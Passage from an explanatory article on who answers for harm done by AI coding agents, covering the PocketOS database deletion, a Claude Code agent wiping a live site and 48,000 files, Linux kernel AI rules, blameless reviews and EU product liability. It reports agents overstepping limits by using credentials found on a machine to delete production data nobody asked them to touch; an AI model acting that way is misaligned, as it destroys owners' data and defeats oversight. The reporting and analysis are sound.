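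Crane considered Railway's failures "arguably worse". Its API deleted a production volume without requiring confirmation, its backups were stored alongside the data they were meant to protect, and a token made for managing domains could delete a database. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. He also objected that Railway had promoted a new connection for AI agents the day before the deletion. The agent called the older API directly instead of using that connection, though his worry is fair as a concern about the future.

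Railway conceded much of this. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that people who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every token had unlimited power, since Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. The PocketOS token was the broadest kind, though Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

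The narrower project tokens that Abdelwahab describes might not have saved the database, because they limit where a program can act, but not what it can do there. Managing customers' domains is probably work on production, and a token limited to production might still have been able to delete a production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Railway offered more detailed permissions for outside apps that customers log in to, but not for a token kept in a file.

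Railway also had a warning 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted on Railway's support forum on 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call and losing production data. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The customer doesn't mention an AI agent, so it gives some support to Amazon's argument about Kiro, that people can make the same mistake by hand. The case is more damaging to Railway, whose staff knew that the API lacked the delay and had just seen a customer lose data that way.

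### The recovery

Railway recovered the data. It keeps "disaster backups" away from its main systems, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday and said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored everything within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave the same figure. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS waited two days.

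If the restoration took half an hour, PocketOS spent most of those two days waiting for someone who knew it was possible. Abdelwahab says the API call had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. The phrase "finding out" also obscures that Cooper knew about the deletion before Crane's first post, which quotes a reply from Cooper on X saying that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". The customer who lost a volume on 13 April heard only that the deletion was permanent, and nobody in the thread mentioned disaster backups.

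By 1 May, volumes deleted through the API were recoverable for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026). Abdelwahab says that Railway now delays the deletion of their backups too. According to Railway's documentation, its command for deleting files from a volume won't run if an AI agent invokes it, but an agent that calls the API directly, as this one did, wouldn't need that command. As of early December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", so customers would be wise to keep a copy elsewhere.

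### The founder's own share

Many readers thought Crane was blaming everyone but himself. *AI didn't delete your database, you did* criticizes his post for lacking accountability and asks why he had an API endpoint that could delete a whole production database, though the endpoint was Railway's. Hacker News commenters pointed to the token on the developer's machine and the lack of a recent backup outside Railway.

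Crane accepted part of the blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him as saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He also compared the vendors to a carmaker whose customers pay for airbags that turn out not to exist. The comparison fits Cursor's advertised guardrails fairly well, but it fits the backups less well because Railway had documented what would happen to them, even if few customers would have read that far.

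Crane's weakest reply was to people who said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he wrote, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. An agent that can search a computer has access to whatever is stored there in readable form. His better defence is that he didn't know what the token could do, which Railway has more or less agreed was easy to miss.

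In a statement to ABC News, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that someone had "granted" a token with full permissions. This wording holds the customer responsible for the agent and for the decision to give it that access, although Cooper also admitted in the statement that the old endpoint lacked the delay.

### Grigorev's deletion

Nolan also reports the case of Grigorev, who was using Claude Code to update a new website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. It destroyed the site's live environment, including a database with years of course data, when it was supposed to remove duplicates. AWS support helped him recover the data.

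He wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". By letting it both make the changes and carry them out, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. He told Nolan he hoped people would learn from his mistakes and build the safeguards into their own work.

The contrast with Crane may reflect their different situations, not just their characters. Grigorev had made the setup mistake and had chosen to let the agent run from start to finish, and Nolan's account doesn't mention any vendor whose advertised protection had failed. Crane could point to a gap that Railway later fixed. He also had paying customers who had lost a weekend's work, and he had contacted lawyers, so he had reason to be careful about admitting fault.

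Grigorev's account shows other engineers what they can change immediately. Crane's was more useful to Railway's customers, because the publicity around it got Railway to change its API within days, which a forum complaint on 13 April had failed to do. Agents have continued to delete data since. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

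### Who controlled each safeguard

Blame is easier to assess by asking, for each safeguard, who could have put it in place and whether it would have made a difference. The Kiro rows assume that the employees' account of the deletion is correct.

| Case | Safeguard | Who controlled it | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | A role that can't delete the environment | Amazon | Yes, whoever or whatever tried |
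| Kiro | A prompt before the deletion | The engineer, within Amazon's rules | Only if the engineer read it and refused |
| Kiro | Peer review for production access | Amazon | Probably |
| Amazon's shop | An up-to-date wiki | Amazon | Probably |
| Amazon's shop | Checking the tool's advice | The engineer | Yes, given a better source to check |
| Amazon's shop | Limits on how far a mistake can spread | Amazon | No, but it would have reduced the harm |
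| PocketOS | No production token within the agent's reach | PocketOS | Yes |
| PocketOS | A token that can change only domains | Railway | Yes |
| PocketOS | A working block on destructive commands | Cursor | Yes |
| PocketOS | A 48-hour delay on API deletions | Railway | Almost all of it |
| PocketOS | A recent backup outside Railway | PocketOS | Most of it |
| Grigorev | A person's approval before the agent carries out changes | Grigorev | Probably, if the deletions were easy to see |

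The delay would have worked at PocketOS because Crane noticed the loss quickly. He says he contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes, which would have left him nearly all of the 48 hours to undo the deletion.

He also asked for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Some Hacker News commenters thought a confirmation step was pointless, since an agent trying to delete something would answer "yes" or make a second API call. That is a good argument against an ordinary confirmation but not against a text message. The delay still looks like the better safeguard, because it doesn't depend on a busy person making the right decision when the message arrives.

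In the PocketOS case, three companies each controlled something that would have prevented nearly all the harm by itself. Each can therefore truthfully say that the data would have survived if one of the others had done its job. The token the customer left lying around and Railway's missing delay were both causes, and neither rules out the other. Asking what would have prevented the loss also gives no sensible way to divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100, because several of the companies would each be assigned all of it.

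Companies want several safeguards, even if one would usually do, because together they can miss far fewer dangerous actions. Suppose that each of four safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten, and that they fail independently. All four will miss one in 10,000, but if a company has let three of them lapse, the last will still miss one in ten. The true benefit is smaller because real safeguards often fail together. For example, somebody in a hurry may both leave a token on a laptop and switch off the prompts.

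### "User error" and "AI error"

"User error" is accurate about some of these links. Someone at PocketOS stored the token, Grigorev made a mistake while setting up his laptop, and an Amazon engineer followed bad advice. But treating user error as the complete explanation implies that the remedy is for users to be more careful, and people who are told to be careful still make mistakes. Of the six safeguards in the Amazon rows, individual engineers controlled two, both of which depended on somebody paying attention at the right moment. Amazon controlled the other four, including the role that would have stopped the deletion even if nobody was paying attention.

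It's also unclear from the phrase "user error" who the user was. Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer who used Kiro had misconfigured the role. If another team had set it up, the engineer may have done nothing worse than accept the access they were given.

The label "AI error" has the opposite weakness. The PocketOS agent did wrong by any ordinary standard, since it used a credential meant for another purpose to delete something nobody had asked it to delete. People who blame Crane "entirely" give this too little weight, because a model that stopped to ask about the mismatched credentials would have prevented the deletion. But the label doesn't explain why a single mistake could destroy both a company's data and its backups. It also leaves customers with little to do except wait for a better model.

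Amazon's own security staff seem to share this view. Eric Brandwine's scheme holds whoever deployed an agent responsible, which is close to blaming "user error", but it also relies on fixed limits to what the agent can do. Amazon says the engineer in the December incident had permissions that were too broad, so those limits were missing or misconfigured.

### Which short-leash steps would have mattered

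Much of the short-leash method would have made no difference in these cases. As far as the published accounts show, none of the harm came from faulty code that a reviewer could have caught in a pull request. Kiro and the PocketOS agent acted directly on live systems, and the Amazon shop engineer followed advice. Frequent commits protect code but can't restore a database. Tests check what a program does, so they wouldn't have caught what an agent did while working on it.

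The permission prompt is the exception. If a PocketOS engineer had been using an agent in manual mode, the agent might have searched for a token without a prompt, since reading project files often doesn't need one. The deletion command would have produced a prompt. The command contained the word "volumeDelete", which ought to worry anyone who had asked for a routine task in staging. The rest was a web address, a token and a string of letters and numbers identifying the volume, with nothing to show that it held production data.

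An engineer who read the command would probably have refused it or at least asked what the volume was for. But they might not have read it, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused so few dangerous commands. Watching the agent without approval prompts would have been nearly useless, because nobody can work out what a command like that does and stop it within nine seconds.

Separating the agent's proposals from their execution would have helped Grigorev. If the agent had only written the changes and he had run them himself, he would have had a chance to see that the automation was about to delete a live site.

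The easiest precaution for PocketOS would have been to keep the domain token off the computer where the agent worked. It would then have mattered much less whether anyone was reading the prompts that Friday afternoon.

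## When the supervising engineer should answer for the code

The usual rule for AI-assisted code is that whoever submits a change answers for it, no matter what wrote it. A coding agent can't repay a customer or lose its job, so blaming it gives nobody a reason to do better. Naming one person for each change also makes it harder to avoid responsibility. After PocketOS lost its database, its founder and its hosting company each focused on the other's mistakes, which is easier when nobody has agreed in advance who answers for what. Engineers who expect to explain a change to their colleagues will probably also read it more carefully, although this may not help much after dozens of prompts in a day.

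The rule is older than AI, since programmers have long answered for code they copied from websites or produced with other tools. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees no need for a new one. According to Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, he wrote in November 2025 that AI is "just another tool", but granted that it can make the result "potentially much more subtle". But subtle faults are harder to find, and it seems unfair to blame someone for a fault they had no real chance of finding.

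### The rule in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system, and its maintainers decide which code goes into it. At their 2025 summit, they agreed that human accountability for every patch was non-negotiable and that they didn't want purely machine-generated submissions. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the resulting policy came out with Linux 7.0.

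The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line to a patch. Only a person can add it, to certify that they have the right to contribute the code under the kernel's licence. That person must also review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

The *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require contributors who put their name on a patch to understand the code and "be able to defend everything you submit". A vibe-coded patch would fail this requirement even if it worked perfectly. Contributors who can't meet it should not submit the code, and if they do, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review.

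The maintainers found it harder to agree on disclosure. The policy originally asked contributors to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag that named the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that model names gave software companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. okTurtles still wants the exact models named, partly to show that the submitter isn't trying to "sneak AI in". Submitters there must also approve their own pull request before asking a maintainer to review it.

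Other kernel developers wanted to drop the tag altogether. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in a July thread about removing the requirement, saying the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas of the kernel. Some developers in the same thread used disclosure to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it, but they didn't need a formal tag for that. Jori Koolstra, quoted in Stoakes (2026), thought the important information was what the model had been used for.

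Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October, about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried the tag. Developers believed AI use was far more common. Many contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out deliberately. Kroah-Hartman changed his mind. The maintainers decided at their Prague summit on 8 October to drop the requirement, and the current policy no longer mentions it.

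The Linux guidelines on tool-generated content still ask contributors to explain which tools they used and for which parts, so the change was smaller than the headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) suggests. After the summit, maintainers still wanted this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, but not in the permanent changelog. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, complains that when terrible defects turn up, nobody will readily know whether AI wrote the code. That makes AI's effect on defects harder to measure, but it matters less for accountability because a person's name is still on every patch.

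In October, Torvalds used Claude Code to address an old slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. According to the New Stack report that Slashdot quotes, the agent wrote the code, tests and initial documentation under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before. Review is meant to catch such bugs, but if Torvalds can submit kernel code without noticing one, the requirement to understand one's code can't mean knowing about every bug in it.

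Some projects refuse AI-written code. The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. The copyright concern complicates the rule that whoever submits code answers for it, because a contributor can read every line of a patch and still have no way of knowing whether the model reproduced somebody else's code. LWN, a news site about Linux development, reported in 2025 that this worried many kernel developers too, but their policy still has the contributor certify the code.

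A ban avoids that problem only if people obey it, and the kernel's experience with its tag suggests that many wouldn't. Torvalds calls such bans "UTTERLY STUPID". The kernel's guidelines still allow small bans, since any maintainer may reject tool-generated contributions outright.

Some maintainers would understandably want that option. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer quit over the time wasted on "AI slop". A reviewer may lose ten evenings to ten careless patches, while the person who sent them risks only a little reputation. Making submitters read their own patches first is partly a way to return that work to them.

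### Amazon's role guideline

A company can reject a patch, and it also decides who gets promoted. In October 2026, Amazon revised its guideline on what it expects from software engineers. The memo that introduced the revision to staff, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, recommends judging engineers by their long-term effect on customers, the business and their teams. Amazon chose not to define good AI practice, because any definition would probably look outdated within a year. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, also describes the change as putting results for customers ahead of how much engineers use AI.

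This is a change of emphasis for a company that had set a goal of 80% weekly use for its Kiro agent. The memo calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. But it also says these measures match results well for now, and urges engineers who haven't adopted AI to do so as soon as possible. An engineer at Amazon could reasonably conclude that someone still monitors the usage figures.

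Long-term outcomes are the better standard. An engineer who ships twice as much code and leaves colleagues to repair it shouldn't get credit for the extra code. According to the memo, however, outcomes appear late and are hard to measure or to separate from other trends.

Luck also makes the standard hard to apply to one person. Suppose a careful engineer and a careless one each ship 100 changes a year, and each change has a 1% chance of causing an incident if the careful engineer ships it and a 2% chance if the careless one does. In about 39% of years, the careful engineer will have at least as many incidents as the careless one. A manager who looks only at the year's results will often blame the wrong person, so it's worth also looking at how each engineer worked.

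### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone, both going back to Aristotle. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known what they were doing or been able to find out.

An engineer has control over a change if they can refuse it, delay it or ask for help without being punished. An engineer who would be fired for regularly clicking "no" doesn't have that control. An engineer is in a position to find a fault if they have the time, skill and information to notice it. The evidence on approval fatigue is relevant here because someone worn down by repeated approvals may miss a fault even when it is on the screen in front of them.

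Open-source contributors usually meet the first condition easily, because they can choose not to send a patch. This makes it reasonable for the kernel project to advise them not to submit code they can't defend. Someone who has to meet a quota at a company is less free to follow that advice. The difference is one of degree, since companies also pay people to write kernel code.

Both conditions concern blame, and an engineer can be accountable without being to blame. If a change fails because of something nobody could have found, the engineer who submitted it is still the natural person to explain what it was supposed to do and help repair it. Teams that tell engineers "you own what you ship" often don't say whether they mean the duty to explain and repair, which is nearly always fair, or the blame, which is fair only if the engineer had control and a real chance to know about the problem.

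### An engineer told to double output

Suppose the online shop's manager tells an engineer to use an agent to double the number of pull requests they merge, from 20 a month to 40. Each contains about 300 lines and takes about an hour to read properly. Reading them all would take 40 hours a month, but the engineer's other duties leave only 20. The engineer can read half the code properly or all of it at twice the speed.

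One of the 40 pull requests is supposed to make the checkout page faster. The page works out the customer's delivery options on every visit, so the agent has the server save them and reuse them for ten minutes. The important part of the diff is two lines long and calls `delivery_options()`. That function is in a file the diff doesn't show, and its result includes the home address of whichever customer is logged in. The server therefore saves one customer's address and shows it to the next. The tests pass because each uses a single customer.

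The engineer spends two minutes on the change and approves it. By evening, 300 customers have seen a stranger's address.

The engineer had control over this change, because rejecting one pull request out of 40 would have had little consequence, but they couldn't examine all 40 closely and still meet the target. As for knowledge, nothing on the screen looked wrong, but opening the other file would have revealed the problem in about a minute. The engineer had reason to look, since experienced programmers know that saved answers can leak from one customer to another. The engineer deserves some blame, though less than someone who had plenty of time to check and didn't.

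The engineer should repair the fault quickly and tell the company the truth about what happened, including that they read the change for only two minutes. They should also write the missing test that uses two customers. Before any of this happened, they should have warned the manager that nobody would properly read half the code. Keeping quiet makes the engineer's position worse, although a new employee might have understandable reasons for doing so.

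The manager didn't know about the two lines and couldn't reasonably have found them. But the manager set the target, and could have worked out how many hours it required and asked for a second reader on anything that touches customers' addresses. So the manager should give the engineer a lower target or more time, and should admit to their own superiors that the target contributed to the leak. If the target came from higher up, as it did at the company that doubled its pull requests, the person who set it should answer for it in the same way.

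The toolmaker had no say in the target, but it had more influence over the faulty lines than the manager did, because it trained or chose the model and designed how the tool presents changes. Its agent could have opened the other file before writing the code, and the tool could have warned the engineer that the saved answer depended on who was logged in. No toolmaker can promise perfect code, but it owes customers honest information about how often its agent makes such mistakes, safeguards that work as advertised, and a serious attempt to fix known faults.

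Small changes to the facts would shift the blame considerably.

| If the facts were different | Who would have more to answer for |
|---|---|
| The engineer had 40 hours for reading and spent half of them on a side project | The engineer |
| The engineer had warned that half the code would go unread, and the manager kept the target | The manager |
| The company required a second reader for checkout changes, and the manager waived this to save time | The manager |
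| The toolmaker had advertised a check for leaked personal data that didn't work | The toolmaker |
| The leak came from an unknown fault in the server software, which no reasonable check would have found | None of the three, though the shop would still owe its customers an explanation |

### The moral crumple zone

When the shop investigates, the easiest fact to find will be that the engineer approved the pull request, which won't include the target or the 20 missing hours.

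In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system tends to take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation at that person's expense. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The blame can fall this way without anyone planning it, because the nearest person is the easiest to see.

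Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain out, and the backup pipes were useless because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed that those valves were closed or directly showed the level of the cooling water. The operators concluded from misleading readings that there was too much water and turned off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

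Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that mistakes by the operators and maintenance workers caused the accident and made it worse. But designers had left out the indicators, and managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Managers had also told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners, and regulators had paid too little attention to valve maintenance. The operators became the public face of the failure, although they had the least influence over these conditions.

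People can be in a moral crumple zone and still be partly at fault. Elish opens with the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had failed at the job's only task, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that rarely needed help, which people do badly.

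Permission prompts can put an engineer in a similar position. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so an employer who relies only on prompts should expect many to get through. Each approval still leaves a record that a person said yes. If the employer also sets a quota that leaves the engineer no time to read the commands, the prompts do more to put the blame on the engineer than to prevent damage.

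That criticism doesn't fit the short leash as okTurtles describes it, which gives the engineer far more control and information than the operators at Three Mile Island had. Problems arise when a company holds engineers accountable for the code, as the method does, but doesn't pay for the hours the method takes. A manager can check for this by asking how often engineers refuse changes or miss a deadline because they are still reading the code, and what happens to them when they do.

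### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does, or the maker if the machine was defective. Matthias argued that this practice fails for machines that learn, because neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control how they will behave. It would then be unfair to blame either one, and blaming the machine would make no sense, so nobody would be responsible for the harm.

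Coding agents seem to fit the description. Nobody at the toolmaker decided that the agent should save customers' addresses, and nobody at the shop asked for it. If the engineer also had no real chance of noticing, nobody appears to meet the conditions of control and knowledge. An organisation worried about this gap in responsibility might be tempted to blame the nearest engineer, and so create a crumple zone.

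People can foresee that an agent will make mistakes without foreseeing which ones. Suppose one change in 500 contains a serious hidden fault. A company that merges 1,000 changes a year should expect about two such faults. Without knowing where they will be, its managers can decide in advance how much to spend on finding them and how tightly to limit the damage they could do. Managers who deployed the agent without adequate checks had control over that decision and the information to make a better one. The toolmaker can make the same kind of estimate from its own testing, usually with much more data.

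Most of the gap in responsibility closes once we ask about the decisions that let a faulty line of code do harm, instead of the line itself. Employers are particularly hard to excuse, because they set the workload and decide what each engineer's account can access. In the Kiro incident, somebody could have found the overly broad access role before any agent used it.

When people share responsibility, each may leave the work to someone else. Five people who are all vaguely responsible for a payment system can easily look after it worse than one. Teams can limit this by assigning separate duties in advance, so that each person answers fully for something they control. For example, the engineer answers for reading the change, the manager for giving the engineer time to read it, and a named person in security for the agent's access.

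Some of Matthias's gap probably remains, because an agent may cause harm in a way that nobody had reason to expect, despite sensible precautions. It seems right that somebody should then have to explain the harm, repair it and compensate the people affected, but that nobody should be blamed.

### Blameless incident reviews

If the shop's engineer expects a reprimand, the safest thing to tell investigators is "I read it carefully and it looked fine", which makes the fault sound like ordinary bad luck. The manager then learns nothing about the two-minute readings and keeps the target, and the next hidden fault gets through the same way.

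A blameless review tries to prevent this by keeping the work of learning from an incident separate from any decision about punishment. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, helped popularise the practice among software companies in 2012. The people involved describe what they did, what they saw and what they expected to happen, without fear of punishment for the account they give. The other participants try to work out why each decision seemed reasonable at the time.

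At the shop, the engineer could then say, "I had nine more to get through that afternoon." That would lead the group to examine the target, the diff that didn't show the other file, and the tests with only one customer. Telling the engineer to read more carefully would be a poor result, since it gives them no more time. A better one would be a test with two customers, a second reader for changes involving addresses, and a limit on how many pull requests one person has to approve a day.

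Aviation has long experience with this separation. Pilots are legally responsible for a plane even while software is flying it, which Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives as an example of a moral crumple zone. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, so that other pilots can learn from them. A pilot who reports promptly is still responsible but can generally avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

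Blameless reviews don't have to let careless people off. An engineer who switched off a required safeguard, lied about running the tests or kept approving unread code after getting enough time to read it can still face discipline. The company should handle discipline separately from the review, with different people, so that an honest account in the review doesn't end in dismissal and discourage the next engineer from giving one.

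A blameless review can also fail by never examining the decisions of the people with the most control. If the shop's manager chairs the meeting and writes the summary, the engineer may well escape punishment while the group spends an hour on the missing test and never mentions the target of 40 pull requests. Someone who doesn't report to that manager should run the meeting and ask the manager the same questions the engineer gets, including what the manager knew about the hours when setting that target.

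## Contracts and legal liability

A fair review may spare the engineer a reprimand, but it doesn't compensate the customers. Sometimes a company has to pay them even when nobody there was careless.

Suppose a small company sells an app that stores people's photos. Its engineer has an agent write a feature that removes duplicates, and the code treats any two photos with the same file name as copies. The tests pass, and the engineer approves the diff. But cameras reuse names such as IMG_0001, so the feature deletes thousands of photos that exist nowhere else.

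### Claims along the chain

A customer who has lost photos would normally start with the company that sold the app. If the company has to pay, it can try to recover the money from the toolmaker. The customer can also sue the toolmaker directly, even though they have no contract.

| Claim | Legal basis | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer against app company | Contract | The company broke a promise, and this caused the loss |
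| Customer against app company | Negligence | The company had a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates |
| Customer against app company, in the EU | Product liability | The app was defective and caused a kind of loss that the rules cover |
| App company against toolmaker | Contract | The toolmaker broke one of its own promises, and no clause excludes the claim |
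| Customer against toolmaker | Negligence or product liability | The toolmaker's carelessness, or a defect in its product, caused the loss |

An app company may have to compensate its customers and then recover nothing from the toolmaker, because their contract made the app company responsible for checking the code. If the app company goes bankrupt, its customers may have only a claim against the toolmaker, which is harder to win. A hosting company is in a similar position to a toolmaker. Any claim PocketOS had against Cursor, the toolmaker, or Railway, the hosting company, would have depended first on what each had promised in its contract.

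### Why the engineer rarely pays

The customers have no contract with the engineer, though in principle they could sue the engineer for negligence. In the United States and most of Europe, however, an employer is liable for harm its employees carelessly cause while doing their jobs. The employer usually has more money and may have insurance, so customers gain little by suing the engineer as well.

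The employer could then try to recover its costs from the engineer, but many legal systems restrict this. California's Labor Code generally makes employers cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of their work. German courts divide the loss according to how careless the employee was. An employee normally pays nothing for a slight lapse, part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and up to all of it for gross negligence or deliberate harm. Missing a bug in a tidy diff would rarely count as gross negligence, but switching off a required safeguard to save time might.

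Freelancers have less protection. Someone who sells an app under their own name contracts directly with the customers and has no employer to pay for a mistake.

### What the toolmakers' terms cover

OpenAI's *Business terms* make customers "solely responsible" for how they use the output and for evaluating whether it is accurate and suitable, with human review "as appropriate". This makes it hard to blame OpenAI for an ordinary bug. If the photo company complained about the duplicate remover, OpenAI could reply that checking the code was the customer's job. The clause doesn't require anyone to read every line, though, and a company that relied on good tests could argue that this was appropriate for its product.

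Business software contracts also commonly disclaim most warranties, or promises about quality. They tend to exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's total liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the photo company pays $12,000 a year for its agent and owes its customers $300,000. Under such a cap, it could recover at most 4% of what it owes, even if it proved the toolmaker broke the contract.

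A contract can't always exclude liability. California law, for instance, doesn't let a contract excuse fraud or wilful injury. A customer also has a better argument if the vendor broke a specific promise, such as an advertised block on destructive commands, than if the complaint is only that the code was bad.

Toolmakers offer more protection against copyright claims. According to ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic*, a summary of the company's commercial terms, Anthropic will defend business customers and pay if outsiders sue them over intellectual property in the output, as long as the customers followed the terms. This promise to cover someone else's losses is called an indemnity. Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers* reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others already offered similar cover by late 2023, though generally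 not to users of free versions.

The indemnity has exceptions. ConductAtlas' *API and Enterprise IP Indemnification Carve-Outs* quotes an OpenAI clause that removes the indemnity if the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe. OpenAI's *Service terms* also warn that code from Codex may be subject to other people's licences. A customer who ignored another company's copyright notice in a generated file could therefore have trouble claiming under the indemnity.

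None of this helps the photo company, because a copyright indemnity pays when somebody claims that the agent copied their code, and the duplicate remover may well be original. Managers who hear that a toolmaker indemnifies its customers should check whether the indemnity covers defects.

Employers should also check which plan their engineers use. Using Claude Code through a Free, Pro or Max plan falls under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which form a contract with the person who signed up. An engineer who writes company code on a personal Pro plan may leave the employer without the commercial indemnity.

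### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Neither a disclaimer in the photo app's terms nor the liability cap in the toolmaker's contract with the app company would defeat a claim. Liability doesn't depend on fault, so the company can't defend itself by showing that its engineer read every line. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

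Software counts as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. Its manufacturer is anyone who develops it, has someone else develop it, or presents it as their own by putting their name on it. The photo company is therefore the manufacturer of its app even if an agent wrote all the code. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial app is liable for the software's defects.

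The rules also reach one-person businesses. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that they matter more than the EU's AI Act to small firms that build software. Januschewsky works in communications, builds tools with Claude Code, and was about to release an app for other people to test. The author expects tools that nobody else uses to fall outside the rules, because they never reach the market. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and the directive also covers products that a business puts to commercial use without selling them. A home-made tool that harmed somebody outside the business might therefore lead to a claim.

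A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. An app that deletes the only copy of someone's family photos would probably be defective, while one that loads slowly would not. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence wouldn't help the photo company, because testing the app with two different pictures called IMG_0001 would have exposed the fault.

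### When the toolmaker is a manufacturer too

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers in its explanatory notes. If an agent deletes private files on somebody's home computer, the agent is the product that caused the damage, so the claim against its maker is fairly straightforward.

Liability is much less clear for code that an agent writes for another company's app. The agent isn't part of the app, and the notes exclude "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product. A claimant could argue that the agent was defective because it wrote dangerous code, or that the code became a component of the app once it was running there. If a court accepted the second argument, customers could demand full compensation from either the toolmaker or the app company and leave the two to divide the cost.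 The toolmaker could still avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or from the app company's instructions.

Toolmakers may also find it hard to rely on permission prompts. Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, and the notes give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. They also say that a warning can't make a defective product safe. A claimant could cite Anthropic's own experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, as evidence that careless approval is foreseeable. But a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a home user who approved the deletion might get less. Approval by an engineer at another company wouldn't reduce what the toolmaker owed that company's customers.

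### Help with proving a claim

Few people who lose their photos could explain what went wrong in the code. If a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't. It will also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

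A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. A claimant who would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link only needs to show that it is likely. The explanatory notes mention claims that would require explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the customer deleted the photos by hand.

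### Which losses count

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes many of the losses that faulty software most often causes.

| What the customer lost | Does the directive cover it? | Another possible route |
|---|---|---|
| A parent's only copies of family photos | Yes, for the cost of restoring them and other material losses | Contract with the app company |
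| A photographer's pictures of a client's wedding | No, because the data had a professional use | Contract |
| A family album that the photographer also used for advertising | No, because the exclusion extends to data with a mixed use | Contract |
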